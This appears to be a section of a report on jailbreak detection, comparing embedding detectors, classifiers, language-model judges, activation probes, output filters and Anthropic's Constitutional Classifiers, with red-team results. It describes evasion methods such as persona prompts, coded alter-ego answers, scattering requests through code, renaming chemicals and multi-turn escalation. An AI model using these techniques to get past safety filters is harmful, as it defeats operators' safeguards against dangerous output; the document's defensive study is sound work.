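An embedding-based detector flags a prompt if its similarity to any stored attack exceeds a threshold. Two prompts can score as similar without sharing a phrase, because the embedding model gives similar embeddings to phrases with similar meanings, such as "has no restrictions" and "may say whatever he likes".

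Comparing embeddings takes little computation. The embeddings that Shen and colleagues used for their map of prompts had 384 numbers each, so comparing one prompt with 1,405 stored attacks would take about 540,000 multiplications. Comparing edit distances would take billions of steps. Most of the computation is in running a small language model once to calculate the new prompt's embedding.

The drawback is that an embedding describes the whole text, including its topic, tone and format, so a harmless adventure set in a castle may be closer to a jailbreak set in a castle than to another harmless prompt. An operator could score each passage of a long story separately and use the highest score, so that the rest of the story doesn't mask a short exemption claim, but this would also make the detector more likely to flag an article that quotes a jailbreak.

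### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier can learn which differences matter. If its training data includes castles in both jailbreaks and harmless games, a castle alone should not make it flag a text. The classifier is often a language model that a developer has trained further to produce a score instead of a reply. Each check means running that model on the text, which can be quick for a small model but take a lot of computation for a large one.

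The classifier still learns from wording, which is why many of the detectors tested for over-defence flagged harmless sentences that contained trigger words.

Prompt Shields, Microsoft's commercial detection service, has a role-play class that includes unrestricted personas and also prompts that attribute human qualities, such as emotions or opinions, to the assistant. A detector that applied this description literally could flag someone who was only chatting with a companion character.

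The operator can have the service block an attack or only annotate it. The sample result marks a jailbreak as detected but not filtered, and doesn't name its class. Microsoft suggests switching from blocking to annotation when false positives are a problem. Its documentation describes what the service is meant to catch but gives no accuracy figures.

### A language model as judge

An operator can also give a general-purpose language model a definition of a jailbreak and ask whether a conversation fits it. The model needs no special training, and the operator can change the definition by editing the instructions. But the model has to process those instructions as well as the conversation, then generate a verdict, so a large model is usually slower and more expensive to use than a small classifier.

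Giarrusso and colleagues collected 1,364 conversations, with an average of 2.95 attacking messages each, and tested GPT-5 as a judge on 91 of them. They kept only successful attacks and left out tasks such as extracting the system prompt, for which they considered malicious intent too subjective to judge. GPT-5 read the user's messages and had to name a jailbreak technique or answer "benign", once with the researchers' taxonomy in its instructions and once without.

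| GPT-5's result | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Detected both times | 58 |
| Detected only with the taxonomy | 13 |
| Detected only without the taxonomy | 2 |
| Missed both times | 18 |

With the taxonomy, GPT-5 detected 71 of the 91 conversations (78.0%), up from 60 (65.9%) without it. It caught 13 that it had previously missed and missed two that it had previously caught, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. However, the test included no harmless conversations, so a judge that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The result therefore can't show whether GPT-5 became better at recognising attacks or just more likely to call any conversation a jailbreak.

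In a separate test, GPT-5 read each conversation without the assistant's final answer and was much worse at identifying the techniques that had worked. At the taxonomy's broadest level, its average recall was 0.22 without the taxonomy and 0.26 with it, compared with 0.17 and 0.23 at the most detailed level. A judge may therefore notice a jailbreak attempt without being able to tell whether it involves persona splitting, so its labels would be a poor way to count such attacks.

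A judge depends less on familiar phrases than a list of rules does, but it still responds to wording. The taxonomy changed the judge's verdicts on the same conversations. The attacker's text could also influence the verdict, as it could influence a model that rewrites prompts.

### Probes on activations

A probe reads activations that the protected model already computes, so it adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, estimates that a probe on all layers of the open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

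Bosco and Srinivasan used a probe to decide when to strengthen a model's refusal direction. They trained it to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then tested it on pairs with similar wording and sentence structure. The probability that it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one was 0.99. For a probe that used only surface features, the probability was 0.54, barely better than guessing. This is good evidence that activations contain information about content that word-matching would miss.

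But the probe could also mistake a suspicious template for a harmful request. It initially flagged 78% of harmless requests placed inside jailbreak templates. Including such examples in training reduced this to zero. In Zamba2-7B, however, the same fix worked at only one of the two places where the researchers measured activations.

The probe's ability to classify content was also limited. When the researchers left the hardest category of harm out of training, the measure of separation on that category was 0.78, down from 0.99. The probe also wrongly flagged 21% of another set of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

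### Checking the answer instead

An output filter can ignore the persona and check the response for dangerous instructions, which are harmful whichever persona gives them. A new framing may get the model to write such instructions, but the filter can still examine them. The filter can also allow harmless responses written in a persona, such as DAN saying that 1 + 1 equals 2.

Early filters didn't do this very well. In 2023, Shen and colleagues added three external safeguards to GPT-3.5. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a service that sorts text into categories such as hate and violence, checked the answer. OpenChatKit's moderation model checked both the question and the answer. NeMo Guardrails used GPT-3.5 itself to judge whether the prompt broke the usage rules. The table shows how much each safeguard reduced the attack success rate.

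| Safeguard | Average reduction, from 0.685 | Reduction for the most effective prompt, from 0.994 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 0.091 | 0.431 |
| OpenChatKit moderation model | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0.019 | 0.024 |

Even with OpenAI's endpoint, the most effective prompt had a success rate of about 0.56. Shen and colleagues suspect that the safeguards' training data limited their effectiveness. For example, one GPT-3.5 answer suggested ways to create hateful material but contained no explicit hate speech.

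The large reduction for the most effective prompt may not reflect better recognition of harmful content. With that prompt, the endpoint reduced success by 0.707 on legal questions and 0.833 on health questions. When users asked the same questions plainly, it didn't reduce success at all. The prompt may have made GPT-3.5 answer in an abusive style that the endpoint flagged regardless of the advice. It could also have made the advice itself worse. An output filter can in principle work regardless of the persona, but the persona's style of speech may still affect the result.

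### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built for a narrower set of serious harms. Its developers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. The version for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry but restricts help with acquiring or purifying certain chemicals.

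A language model without safety training then writes examples of both allowed and prohibited questions and answers. The developers expand this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and combining them with known jailbreak techniques. They also add ordinary harmless text and new attacks written by a language model. They then train one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. To cover a new kind of harm, they can revise the constitution and generate new training data.

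The input classifier also learns to block attempts to set up a code with the model, since a coded answer could get past the output classifier. So although the system mainly filters by content, it also filters to some extent by how a request is made.

The output classifier updates its score after every token and can stop the answer partway through. By the end of training, it uses the highest score so far:

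*s*ₜ = max(σ(*z*₁), σ(*z*₂), …, σ(*z*ₜ))

Here *z*ₜ is the raw score after token *t*, and σ converts it to a probability. This scoring method suits dual answers, although Sharma and colleagues don't discuss them. An opening refusal may affect how the classifier scores the alter ego's answer, but it doesn't lower the final score through averaging. A disclaimer at the end can't lower the score either.

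The published results come from two versions. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first version, and about 183 actively participated. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Their task was to find a universal jailbreak, an approach that works on nearly every question in a domain. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and rewards went up to $15,000.

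The participants tried DAN, role-play, encodings and gradual build-ups, among other methods. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as those from a model without safeguards. One report seemed to meet this standard, but a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged an answer.

In the most successful reports, attackers mainly reworded the questions to sound harmless or asked for very long answers that gained points in the automated scoring. Sharma and colleagues don't give separate success rates for persona prompts. This first version resisted attacks but also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which most users wouldn't accept.

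The second version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content, and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests that included some new attack methods, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Running the model with them cost 23.7% more.

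The researchers also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, with instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning and with 32 examples. The trained classifiers were more robust than all three setups, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run. But people hadn't spent thousands of hours attacking this second version of the classifiers, so its low refusal rate shouldn't be combined with the first version's results.

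In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration. The technology news site The Decoder (2025) quotes Anthropic's Jan Leike as saying that someone passed all eight levels after about 300,000 messages and an estimated 3,700 hours of collective effort. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak at that point, but Anthropic later reported that its bug bounty programme had produced one.

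### The 2026 successor

Further tests revealed two weaknesses in the original design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, such as a computer program, and ask the model to reassemble it. An attacker could also make the model disguise its answer, for instance by replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words. An output classifier that doesn't receive the prompt may be unable to decode the replacements.

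These disguises also make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, one such attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32.3%. Cunningham and colleagues worry that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This provides some context that an output filter could miss. For example, if a prompt tells an alter ego to speak in code, the exchange classifier can use the prompt to interpret the coded answer.

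The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the separate classifiers, so the researchers next tried a cascade. A smaller classifier checked everything and sent about 10% of traffic to a larger one. In the final system, a probe replaced the smaller classifier. If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a larger classifier examines it too, and the system combines their scores:

*z* = 0.55 *z*_probe + 0.45 *z*_classifier

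A single odd token could easily trigger a probe that scores every token separately, so the researchers train it on scores averaged over 16 tokens. Suppose one token has a raw score of 8 and the other 15 have scores of −2. The odd token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score of −1.375 gives about 20%. In live use, a running average weighted toward recent tokens also reduces the effect of a single odd token.

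For each system, testers tried to find one attack that would get it to answer eight questions about the same kinds of weapons. The table shows the number of attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

| System | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Attacks per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
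| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system has the lowest rate of serious attacks, but that rate is based on a single success. If successes were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which includes the rates for all the other systems. The evidence is much stronger for the reduction in cost than for the improvement in robustness.

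Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares two different measures. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals for a chemical-weapons filter in a small sample, while the 0.05% was the share of a month's traffic that the new system would have refused. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073%, which makes the improvement about a third. The new rate is still low, at 50 refusals in 100,000 queries, and some of those may be real attacks.

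Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, and Anthropic knew of none when it announced the system in January 2026. Participants in the reward programme also found none for the cascade without a probe, but experts working outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### What content filters miss

A content filter covers only the harms its developers chose. A filter for chemical weapons is not designed to stop DAN from writing a phishing email or insulting the user. Expanding it to cover every rule in a chatbot's policy would be harder than covering a few kinds of weapon, partly because some of those rules concern legal advice and political messages, which are often harmless. A manner detector can flag the DAN prompt regardless of what the user asks next.

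Attackers can also spread harm over several turns. Giarrusso and colleagues' "data poisoning" family includes conversations that begin innocently and gradually become more harmful. Attacks in this family succeeded in 34 of 198 conversations (17.2%), the highest rate of the seven families they tested, though impersonation and fiction followed closely at 15.1%. The researchers argue that categories of harm reveal little about the intermediate steps, because each message may look harmless.

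Splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking steps is less of a problem for an output filter if the conversation ends with one clearly harmful answer, because the filter can miss every earlier step and still catch that answer. Detection is much harder when the attacker collects many harmless-looking pieces and combines them outside the chat, since no single answer contains the full instructions. An exchange classifier can connect pieces within a conversation, but an attacker could collect them in separate conversations or from different accounts.

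### Combining detectors

Operators can combine two detectors so that either one can block an attack, which means an attack must get past both. Suppose an input filter misses 20% of attacks and an output filter misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, only 2% of attacks get past both. But if the input filter also misses every attack that the output filter misses, 10% get through, and the input filter adds only false alarms.

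If both detectors must agree to block a prompt, false alarms fall but missed attacks increase. If the detectors miss 20% and 10% of attacks, and their mistakes are independent, the system blocks only 72% (0.8 × 0.9). This is why the first stage of a cascade needs a broad rule.

Sharma and colleagues measured how much each added layer of defence helped on a sample of prompts from their testing programme. With safety training alone, about 14% of attacks succeeded. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The attackers had often softened their questions to get past the classifiers, and even a model without safety training gave sufficiently harmful answers to only about 16% of these prompts. The percentages wouldn't apply to blunter requests.

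Different kinds of detector seem to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining the two classifiers. They chose the weights for combining scores on the same data they used for testing, which could exaggerate the benefit a little, but the result supports using different kinds of evidence.

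A cascade can also use much less compute. In the version with two classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second. If the second uses 1 unit per exchange and reads 10% of traffic, the average is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units. A probe uses almost no compute and sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the average falls to about 0.055 units. This is roughly an eighth of the earlier average, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

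### What signatures still add

Signatures can help decide which prompts need a closer look. Suppose a rule for well-known persona-splitting phrases flags another 0.1% of traffic and sends it to the second stage of a cascade like Anthropic's. That stage's workload would rise from 5.5% to 5.6% of traffic, an increase of about 2%.

Analysts can also use signatures to link incidents that involve the same prompt. An output filter might block one user's question about explosives and another's about poisons without showing that both users pasted in the same alter-ego prompt. Analysts can match such prompts by edit distance because the reusable part is often much longer than the question. Shen and colleagues grouped their collection this way, which lets an analyst read one typical prompt from each group instead of every prompt.

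Once an analyst has found a successful prompt, they can search the logs for its distinctive phrases to look for other copies, including ones used for harms that the content filter doesn't cover. Developers can then train the model and its classifiers on that prompt and variations of it. Edit distance would miss thorough rewrites, so an analyst can use embeddings to look for groups of prompts that describe the same trick in other words.
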